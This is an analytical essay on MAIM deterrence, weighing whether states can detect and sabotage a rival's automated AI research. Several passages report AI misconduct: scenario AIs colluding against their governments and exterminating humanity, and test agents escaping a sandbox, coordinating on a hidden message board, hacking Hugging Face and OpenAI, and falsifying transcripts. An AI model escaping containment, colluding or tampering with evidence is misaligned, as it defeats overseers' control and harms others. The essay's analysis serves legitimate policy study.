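| January | AI triples the pace of algorithmic research | 11 | A few dozen American officials know, and so does China, through spies |
| March | AI automates coding | 9 | The President has seen an early version by May, and China still has a spy |
| August | AI matches the best humans at all AI research | 4 | The White House grasps that AI now dominates AI research, and so does China |
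| October | A whistleblower reveals that the newest AI may be working against its makers | 2 | The public and all foreign governments know |
| November | AI becomes vastly better than humans at AI research | 1 | China, now three months behind, asks for a pause |
| December | Superintelligence | 0 | American leaders are using it as an adviser |

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February, and DeepCent uses it to speed up its own research. Before the US catches the last spy through wiretaps in August, China also learns how OpenBrain's next model works and what the company plans after that. Britain, an American ally, knows less, because OpenBrain's promise to share models before deployment covers only public releases.

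Yet China tries to catch up with OpenBrain rather than use what it knows to sabotage the company. This choice is plausible but awkward for MAIM. A government that can steal a rival's work has a reason to let the rival continue, because sabotage would destroy the research it hopes to copy.

After the theft, the US President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a closely guarded site, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers, but by October officials consider such strikes too extreme to be likely.

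That month, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the suspect AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for an agreement to pause, but the American President refuses because the United States is winning. The two countries' AI systems later negotiate a peace deal that serves only the AIs, and in 2030 they exterminate humanity.

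In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down its best AI and trains a safer one, which speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. By December it has lost its lead. China fears that America's larger supply of chips will soon restore that lead and considers going to war, but the two governments cannot agree on a way to slow down. By February 2028 the United States is ahead again, and its cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 percent, so three months of work takes five, but China's work continues. Superintelligence arrives in April, four months later than in the race ending. The two countries make a treaty in July, after their AI systems have struck a secret bargain in which China's AI betrays its own government.

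Cyberattacks have much the same effect in tabletop exercises. A MIRI essay reports that each side commonly sabotages the other covertly, which slows both, but its writer had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in a game. This is weak confirmation because the sample is small and one of the games is called AI 2027, so it may not be independent of the scenario with that name.

Neither ending tests MAIM properly, because no government in the story announces in advance that it will sabotage a recursion. The committee therefore never has to weigh such a threat, and a credible one might have changed two votes. But the story does show one way that the threat could never arise, which is that each government learns enough to be alarmed and concludes that its best chance is to move faster.

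### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

DeepCent's fear of falling behind has a simple arithmetical basis. At the ordinary pace of research, a two-month lead is worth two months of progress. When AI speeds up the leader's research, the same lead is worth more:

lead in capability ≈ lead in time × speedup.

The leader's lead in capability, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace, is its lead in time multiplied by its average speedup over that time. In the story, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. OpenBrain's algorithmic research was going ten times faster than normal in June and goes 25 times faster in August. If the pace rose steadily in between, OpenBrain has made about 35 months of ordinary progress in those two months, which puts DeepCent almost three years behind by this measure. DeepCent is also falling further back, because its own research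 goes only ten times faster than normal.

If sabotage stopped OpenBrain completely, DeepCent, working at its own pace, would need about three and a half months to make up 35 months of progress, or somewhat less if it accelerated. An outage of a week or two would leave DeepCent behind.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts actual Chinese models about four months behind American ones on a combined measure of AI capabilities, though it says the true gap is probably larger. At a tenfold speedup, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of ordinary progress. The leader may also have close rivals at home. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the scenario, two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. A foreign government that disabled OpenBrain alone would gain little, because another American company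 would soon reach the point where OpenBrain had been.

This argument is weaker if progress levels off, because the follower then reaches the same plateau a few months after the leader and the gap closes. A lead in capability then matters only if the leader can turn it into power before the follower arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that even non-explosive recursion could keep a state ahead for years or indefinitely. That seems possible if the leader keeps improving faster or uses its advantage to hold rivals back. But a head start alone does not guarantee a lasting lead. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole lead through two months of caution.

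### When the clock starts

The length of the detection window depends on which development rivals count as the first usable sign. If they waited until the leader had a weapon that threatened them, they would have the best evidence but would probably be too late. In the race ending, the armies of drones and the new missile defences appear only in 2028 and 2029, because factories have to build them. By then superintelligence has been running for months. OpenBrain's AI takes over the company's computer security as early as September 2027, so a rival that waited for the weapons would have to attack a project defended by superhuman AI. Cyberweapons would give even less warning, because they need no factories. American officials in the story see a critical advantage in cyberwarfare in February 2027, before AI has automated coding.

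The start of a recursion, an earlier sign, comes in August 2027, four months before superintelligence, so a response that takes five months would finish a month too late. MIRI makes the same point without dates, calling a reaction at this stage "as late in the game as one could possibly react".

Political decisions do not speed up along with AI research, and a government that tried to act faster could take on more risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century that runs ten times faster, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". If AI research ran at ten times its normal pace, a project would make ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms while a government deliberated for one month.

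If rivals start counting in January, when AI triples the pace of research, or in March, when it automates coding, they have nine to eleven months. That is enough time for a warning or two and then a five-month response. But the early signs look much like ordinary progress. By Kokotajlo's estimate, AI had already doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies by August 2026, and a government that treated a doubling as the first sign of a bid for dominance would have had to sabotage several companies at once. Outsiders would also have difficulty learning of a tripling. OpenBrain keeps its January model secret, and China knows the model's capabilities only because it has had spies inside the company for years.

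## What a rival state can see of progress inside AI companies

A government can watch a foreign AI company's inputs, its activity or the capability of its systems. Inputs are the company's chips, buildings and electricity. Activity is what the chips are computing, such as answers for customers, the training of a new model or automated research. Capability is what the resulting AI can do. Inputs are by far the easiest to observe, but MAIM depends mainly on observing the other two, because a recursion is a kind of activity and a decisive advantage comes from capability.

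The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that the proposal underestimates this difficulty. He wrote that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, and that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. He added that many developers work at scattered sites, which are hard for any intelligence service to cover, and that the spying MAIM requires could itself provoke a crisis.

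### Chips, buildings and power

The largest AI data centers are almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database of 13 large American sites, which the research group compiled from satellite images, building permits and other open sources. Analysts identify the sites by their enormous cooling equipment and use the size of that equipment to estimate how much power each site uses. These sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. A rival state should therefore learn of a giant data center well before it runs at full capacity.

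*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how quickly computing sites become harder to detect as they shrink. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, everything fits into a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

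These figures apply if nobody is trying to hide anything. If a state is hiding its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A state could also split a project up. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, which could all be used to train one model if the developers could spread the training across the clusters.

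*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible and might be undetectable once running. But large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater, and satellites could detect the construction if analysts monitored cable-laying ships and fabrication yards. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the digging as mining.

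A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the largest AI data center in the world in mid-2024, but it would have only a fourteenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2, the largest site of 2026. A state could therefore hardly hide a project that needed as much computing power as the leading companies use, but it might hide one that needed much less. Better algorithms make such a project more feasible every year. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images "easily" reveal undeclared data centers, which is right for the largest sites but too confident for smaller ones.

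A rival state can also use sales records to trace AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were somewhere in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret project, and it is high. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, since these estimates rely on public information.

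### What the chips are doing

Even a complete map of data centers would not show a government what they are being used for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates a Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts and $9 billion. It lists the user as Google DeepMind but marks this as "speculative". If analysts cannot be sure who is using an openly acknowledged American site, they have little hope of telling from outside whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to do research.

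Thermal satellite images reveal a little more. SatVu, which sells them, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images show when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before any announcement. That would help a government work out when a site opened. But a recursion could begin in a data center that had been running for years, when its owner moved chips from serving customers to automated research.

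A rival therefore needs people or software inside the company to see activity. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy at most companies, where one unknown flaw in employees' phones or messaging software would be enough. Shah and Feldman (2026) also point out in Lawfare that Chinese and American companies sometimes rent space in the same data center, where a spy could plant a device beside the target's machines without complicated hacking.

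A recursion should be easier for a spy to discover than most secrets. Managers would have to assign it a large share of the company's chips, and researchers would notice that machines had taken over their work. In the comments on Wildeford's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would probably take months to make meaningful progress, and that rivals could detect them in that time. This is plausible if a rival has already penetrated the company, but much less so if it has to find the right company first.

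Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, and several more in allied European countries. Some spread their work over many sites. Infiltrating one company might take years, so an intelligence service would have to choose its targets long before it knew which company would matter. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could eventually help with dispersed projects, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

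Spying also creates dangers. The access a government needs to monitor a rival's progress also lets it steal the research, and the rival cannot tell which it intends. Arnold notes that the Cold War superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. He also expects states to spread false information to make their AI look less advanced than it is. A government that discovered such deception would have reason to distrust its other evidence too.

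### Chips as a guide to capability

Rivals ultimately fear capability, which they might hope to infer from inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to create a model and its performance on standard tests. This is strong evidence that computing power matters, but a high correlation over a very wide range of models can still leave large differences between two models that used similar amounts. A government that relied on computing power alone could therefore misjudge a particular rival's model.

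According to Arnold, governments should also follow talent, energy, new algorithms, new designs for AI models and ways of learning more from less data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model apparently matched leading American models with much less money and infrastructure, so an analyst who had only counted chips would have expected a weaker one. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms.

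It is less clear how much R1 surprised American intelligence. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at the Hoover Institution, said that it surprised the CIA and investors but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. DeepSeek had published research openly since 2023, including five papers examined in a Hoover Institution study of its staff. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, but cautions that most of what the agencies knew is classified. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that any early knowledge did not reach them as a warning.

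According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. An AI company may well be the best-informed source on its own lead, but it also has a stake in the answer.

Five months after R1 appeared, officials were still arguing about what it showed. A senior American official told reporters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. The Japan Times (2025) described a growing belief in Washington that the company's capabilities "may have been exaggerated" and relied heavily on American technology.

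If that belief was right, R1 is weaker evidence for Arnold than it first appears, because chips may have been a decent guide to DeepSeek's progress and the mistake was to undercount them. If DeepSeek's own account was right, chips were a poor guide even when counted correctly. Either way, Washington needed months to judge how DeepSeek had built R1, even though it had the model and the published research. R1 was also an easy case, because DeepSeek was a follower that had caught up openly, while a leader conducting a secret recursion would publish nothing.

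A fast takeoff would make this problem worse. Arnold doubts that spies could discover a sudden breakthrough, and their governments understand it, before the developer used it. He has in mind Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days", which is faster than most current forecasts. But if judging R1 took five months, a takeoff of several months would also be too fast for a government that waited to be sure.

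### False alarms and missed projects

A rival state can raise an alarm about a danger that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). In Arnold's hypothetical example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead and begins sabotage, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. For a false negative, Arnold imagines American agencies missing a powerful new model design, so that China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

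Even with good analysts, false positives become a serious problem when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a government watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a recursion. Its analysts recognise a recursion 90 percent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10 percent of the time. On average, they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three are false.

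The government could demand stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 2 percent, but analysts then recognise a recursion only 60 percent of the time. Most alarms will be correct, but the government can stop at most 60 percent of recursions because it will miss the rest. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real, and only better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. Much of the danger of early attack lies in how a government chooses between these errors when it fears that waiting could be fatal.

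Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their projects to scrutiny partly for this reason, but Arnold is not optimistic that either the United States or China would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones accurately and in time.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

The easiest way to learn what a company's AI can do is to test its released models, which anyone can do. But companies also have more capable systems that they have not released, and outsiders know about those mainly from what the companies tell them. In October 2026, Anthropic published a paper on 3-SAT, a central problem in the theory of computing, and in December OpenAI published papers on topology, the mathematics of shapes. Both companies' results came from internal models. A proof is an unusually good sign of capability because outsiders can check it. But outsiders saw these proofs only because the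 companies chose to publish them, and a government secretly trying to build superintelligence would not publish its own.

An accident in the summer of 2026 gave outsiders a view of an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sold to the public. The company had trained the internal model to be more persistent and better at working in groups, a difference that a rival state could not have detected by counting chips.

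How long OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing is more telling still:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Left one another messages on an improvised message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both |
| June 26–27 | Took control of a system that supplied them with software | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a test that they allowed to continue |
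| July 4–7 | Overloaded the same system until it failed | Staff found the takeover, blocked the known routes and restarted the tests |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | Broke into OpenAI's own research computers | A new alarm led staff to connect the agents to Hugging Face |

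OpenAI made the connection 55 days after its staff first saw the message board and nine days after the break-in began. The victim had already gone public before OpenAI suspected anything. For an outside government with a three-month detection window, a 55-day delay would use up about three-fifths of that time.

In June, the security tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to the right test, but they misjudged its importance. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. A foreign spy who copied all of the company's security alerts might have made the same mistake.

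Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks that followed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The events were hard to understand even with full access to the records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. There was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Until their third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, when it was actually the name of an agent coordinating much of the work.

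The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had made one command look like another, although always on a small scale and as an experiment. An intelligence service that stole such transcripts would have to work out whether they were accurate without being able to ask OpenAI's staff.

Outsiders might be able to detect a recursion even though OpenAI could not follow events inside its own computers. OpenAI had not planned the break-in and was not looking for one, whereas a recursion would be a deliberate project with managers, a budget and an allocation of chips. A spy could learn of the decision to start one without understanding any of the machines' work. Outsiders can also have evidence that the company lacks, as Hugging Face did when it found the attack first.

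The incident is better evidence about the later stages of a recursion. Once thousands of agents were doing the research, the company itself might take weeks to understand what they had achieved, and a spy inside it would take at least as long. Some of the agents' work could also be very fast. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A rival would therefore do better to watch for the decision to start a recursion than for its results. That means relying on human sources, who are slow to recruit and easy to lose.

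### Whether tighter security would narrow the view

For now, the best argument that rivals can see enough is that AI companies guard their secrets badly. Arnold, despite his doubts, calls security "shockingly lax" even at the largest Western laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues go further, arguing that a company could not realistically keep its secrets from a superpower and that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many other staff would have trouble passing security vetting. A company that dismissed all these people would lose them to other countries, and it would have to move everyone else somewhere isolated. They think this would fail, damage American AI and alarm rivals into escalating.

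This is a good argument that a superpower will obtain some secrets, but MAIM works only if it learns of a recursion while there is still time for sabotage. A spy who steals a finished model six months late has beaten the company's security without helping deterrence. Even imperfect security can therefore undermine MAIM if it delays the discovery long enough.

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford's essay concedes that heavily secured projects are "harder to surveil" and are among the developments that could make states less vulnerable to one another. The commenter suggests that states might agree to counter such developments by being more open about how much computing power they have and what they use it for.

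Companies also have reasons to tighten security that are unrelated to rival states. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut its test environment's connections to the outside world, locked away the internal models involved and planned closer monitoring of its agents. It did this to contain its own AI, but it would also block many of the routes a foreign intelligence service could use. The monitoring could help a spy who does get in, however, because it produces more detailed records.

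Tighter security in the United States would mostly affect what China can see. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are already much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Chinese companies often release their models openly, which shows outsiders what those models can do. But they could stop, and a company attempting a recursion would have strong reason to. American officials would then know roughly how large China's biggest data centers were but very little about what was happening inside them.

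## Where to draw the line that triggers sabotage

Even a government with good sources inside a rival's AI companies would have to decide which development should trigger sabotage. Under the first three conditions on MIRI's checklist, this red line must be one that a state has to cross before its AI becomes dangerous, that rivals can see it cross, and that both sides know in advance. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds it unclear where any state's red lines on AI are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests training a model with advanced hacking abilities as one example, but leaves open which activities could serve as red lines.

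### The recursion line

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. Hendrycks later described the line more concretely, in a version MIRI quotes, as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

This line meets the first requirement fairly well. If superintelligence can come only from a recursion, no state can build it without crossing the line. But only "fully" automated research crosses the line, so a company whose staff still did a twentieth of the research might reach superintelligence only a little later without crossing it. MIRI also thinks an acceptable use of AI, such as autonomous software development, is very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A state might get from one to the other without any recursion.

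The second requirement is harder to meet because outsiders would need a source inside the company to learn that machines had taken over its research.

The usefulness of a red line depends on how it is worded. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, who disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger. Governments can easily communicate a test score, but a harmless model might reach it and a dangerous one might not. "Self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but people could argue endlessly about what counts. Another researcher thought that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless.

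The two sides must also share some idea of why the line matters. Interviewees who knew the Chinese AI community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. This evidence is thin, dates from 2025, and concerns researchers rather than officials. But if the Chinese government shared that scepticism, it might not see why automated research should alarm Washington, and could cross the line without expecting much of a response.

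### Salami slicing

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. They ask what level of AI would be too much for China if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. They and MIRI call this the "salami slicing" problem.

Thomas Schelling analysed how salami tactics weaken a threat. An aggressor takes steps too small to trigger the defender's promised response, and each step makes that promise less credible, according to War on the Rocks. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of territorial expansion, treats each slice as a fait accompli, such as a new fortification, that the adversary must either accept or try to reverse.

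Even without intending to, AI companies can advance in steps that are each too small to trigger sabotage. Each new model speeds up research a little, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons to use it. These steps are harder to respond to than an expansionist state's, because a state that builds a fort on disputed land at least reveals something about its intentions.

Figures from Anthropic show how unclear the level of automation already is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. According to The Decoder, Claude was writing over 80 percent of Anthropic's production code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Yet the company did not believe that AI had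 doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A rival could therefore have put Anthropic's automation at 26, 80 or over 90 percent in the same summer, and could not have worked out from any of these figures how fast the research was going.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that such measures can be used to decide when to stop, because nobody knows what value would indicate too much risk. They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold at which its own measurements would trigger limits.

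Human control also declines gradually. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the person need not understand what they approve. They found that in open-source AI projects, by June 2026, human reviewers made 36 percent as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as reviewers made on code in early 2024. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and the leading companies may work differently. Still, a company could have a person approve every step and deny indefinitely that its research was fully autonomous.

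Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the approval means anything by having auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop. This would make "human control" much more definite, but no leading company has tried it, and a hostile government could not run this test from abroad.

### Ability or use

MIRI considers drawing the line earlier, at building AI that can run a recursion rather than at running one. Western leaders faced a similar choice over Iran. Hymans and Gratias contrast Barack Obama's red line, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with Benjamin Netanyahu's, no Iranian nuclear weapons *capability*. In their account, Netanyahu's position treats having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as practically equivalent to having a bomb. Uranium can be physically measured, but AI ability has no such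 measure, and MIRI gives three reasons why a line based on it would be difficult to use.

AI abilities tend to grow together, so a company that trains a model to write better software probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it wants to. If the line is set at AI research ability, better programming tools might therefore trigger sabotage, although Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave ordinary AI services alone.

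Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. MIRI gives the example of how good the next model will be at finding flaws in software. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe training outcomes as difficult to predict. A company could therefore cross the line by accident and find out afterwards. A threat can prevent such accidents only if it keeps developers well short of the line.

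Finally, a model's abilities can keep growing after its main training. Developers can train it further or add software that lets it use tools and complete longer tasks. A model might therefore cross the line within months, without another large training run for a rival to notice.

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford's essay has a good answer to all three points. A recursion is an *application* of AI, so the line concerns what a state does with its models, not everything they might be able to do. A company could hardly set thousands of AIs to work on its research by mistake. But this answer moves the line back to a very late point, which might leave rivals too little time, because a company with a capable model may need only to assign it enough chips and take people out of the process. A line based on ability would give rivals more time, but it would be harder to define and leave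 more room for dispute.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion is already a useful red line, and that deterrence does not require a precise one. They see deterrence as shaping how a rival perceives risk. Governments can do this with precise red lines, but also with continuing talks and strategic ambiguity, which leaves a rival unsure exactly what would trigger a response.

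Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a vague red line is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken the grid down. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people, while tax law, which largely avoids such words, is particularly fragile.

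They would start with an ambiguous line and use detailed talks to clarify how each state would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. They think inspections could help states commit to earlier lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to be a workable one.

Ambiguity has some merit, because a precise line can seem to permit everything short of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that by singling out uranium enrichment above 90 percent in its Iran policy, the Obama administration gave the impression that it would tolerate other steps, such as warhead design. A government that named only "full" automation as its line might likewise seem to accept 95 percent automation.

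The grid is a poor analogy, however. An attack on a grid is easy to recognize, because the power goes out and nobody causes a blackout in another country as part of ordinary business. The ambiguity is mainly about how much damage would be too much. With AI research, a rival may be unsure whether anything has happened, when it happened and whether it was hostile. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that deterrence policies usually keep some ambiguity about the *response*, which is much easier to tolerate than ambiguity about what triggers it. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may never have wanted to attack it. AI companies, by contrast, have a strong reason to automate more of their research every month.

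The legal analogy has a similar weakness. People learn what "reasonable" means because courts apply it to one case after another and explain their decisions. No court would judge an AI project before a rival sabotaged it, and the state that felt threatened would decide for itself. Talks could partly replace the courts if someone conducted them, but according to *AI Security Priorities*, no American office is responsible for extending deterrence to threats involving AI.

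Ambiguity about where the line is can fail to deter a state that advances in small steps. Suppose the state believes there is an even chance that its rival is bluffing, and that a serious rival would attack at some level of automation between 60 and 100 percent, with every level equally likely. Going all the way from 60 to 100 then carries a 50 percent risk of attack, which might well deter the state. But each one-point step carries a risk of less than 2.5 percent. The risk of going from 60 to 61 is 1.25 percent. If the state reaches 90 percent unharmed, it will put the chance of a bluff at 80 percent and the risk of the next step at 2 percent.

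If the state were sure its rival was serious, the risk would rise from 2.5 percent for the first point to 10 percent at 90, and to certainty for the last. Uncertainty about where the line is can therefore deter quite well. Deterrence fails when the state also doubts that there is a line, because each step it takes without being sabotaged strengthens that doubt.

This is a good argument for the early warning actions that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, since a mild attack at 70 percent would show that the threat was real. But the target has to recognise the attack as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training is unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. A company that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will try to fix the bug and continue training.

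*Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes how Russia uses deniable attacks, such as damage to undersea cables in the Baltic, to signal that an adversary should quietly change its behaviour. The secrecy lets the adversary comply without public embarrassment, but Western governments may also play down such incidents in public. A state that wanted to warn a rival over AI would probably also have to send an explicit private message.

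### A company at 50, 80 and 95 percent

Suppose AI does 50, then 80, then 95 percent of a company's research, measured by how long people would have taken to do the same work. If AI does its part almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the research goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − share automated).

This is an upper limit, because experiments take time and people have to check results. The timing below assumes that the speedup minus one doubles every five months, which was Kokotajlo's estimate for coding.

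| Share automated | Greatest possible speedup | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 months |
| 95% | 20 times | 11 months |

If the line were set at 50 percent, a rival that needed five months to respond would have plenty of time. But it would have almost no justification for sabotage, because the company would be doing much the same as its competitors, quite possibly including some in the rival's own country.

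At 80 percent, the rival would have serious reason to worry, because one month's lead could be worth five months of ordinary progress. It would still have 11 months before the company reached 95 percent. Yet the company could truthfully say that people chose its research goals and approved the results, and that it had done nothing new that week. The rival could justify a demand for inspections, and perhaps limited sabotage if it had announced this threshold in advance, but it would find it very hard to justify destroying data centers.

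The case for sabotage would be strongest at 95 percent automation, but the company could then make up to 100 months of ordinary progress, more than eight years' worth, during a five-month response. It would still not have crossed a line set at fully automated research, and it might cross that line just by moving its last few researchers to other work.

The rival would thus have its best opportunity to act before it had its best justification. If it had to choose, the least bad point to act would probably be somewhere between 80 and 95 percent, and only after a clear warning. Agreeing on a number would matter more than which number was chosen. Even an arbitrary threshold could mark a definite point in a gradual change, if both governments had accepted it and could measure it the same way.

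A slow takeoff does not by itself make MAIM work. If a company went from 50 percent to full automation in two weeks, a rival that could see it would have little doubt that something extraordinary was happening, but almost no time to respond. If the same change took two years, the rival would have time but might never see a clear moment to act. MIRI would avoid this problem by drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power. A line at recursion would work best in a slow takeoff that begins with a distinct decision, such as an order to stop requiring human approval. Without such a decision, the extra time helps mainly if governments use it to agree on a threshold before one of them reaches it.

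## Whether sabotage can stop a hardened, distributed or rebuilt project

A government that picks a sensible threshold and attacks in time may still only delay the rival project. Stopping a project means keeping it from reaching its goal for as long as the attacks continue, not just making it get there later. Deterrence by denial requires sabotage that comes close to stopping the project, because a state that expects only a delay may decide to accept the delay.

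Suppose a project needs 11 months of work, and a rival attacks it every six months, destroying three months of progress each time. The first attack, in month 6, leaves the project with three months of progress. By month 12 it has nine, and the second attack cuts that to six. It finishes five months later, in month 17, before the third attack.

Both attacks succeeded, and together they gained the rival six months. That is just long enough to count as a delay in Delaney's estimate of how likely China is to delay American AI, but the state would still have its superintelligence.

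Sabotage prevents a project from finishing, instead of only delaying it, once attacks destroy progress as fast as the project makes it. If each attack set the project back four months, it would finish in month 23, but with six-month setbacks it would never finish as long as the rival could keep attacking.

A short project leaves time for few attacks. At the same rate of attack, a project that needed only five months of work would finish before the first attack, and one that needed seven would suffer a single attack and finish in month 10. A project that needed 35 months would suffer ten attacks and take 65 months. Repeated sabotage therefore works best against slow projects. The first attack on a fast project has to do nearly all the damage.

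A six-month delay might still be useful, because a rival four months behind could catch up, or the two governments could negotiate. But if the rival only used the time to catch up, both states would end up close to superintelligence, which is the outcome MAIM is meant to prevent.

### How much damage one attack could do

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are very vulnerable. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They also think the supply of the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. If so, a single attack could delay a project by far more than three months.

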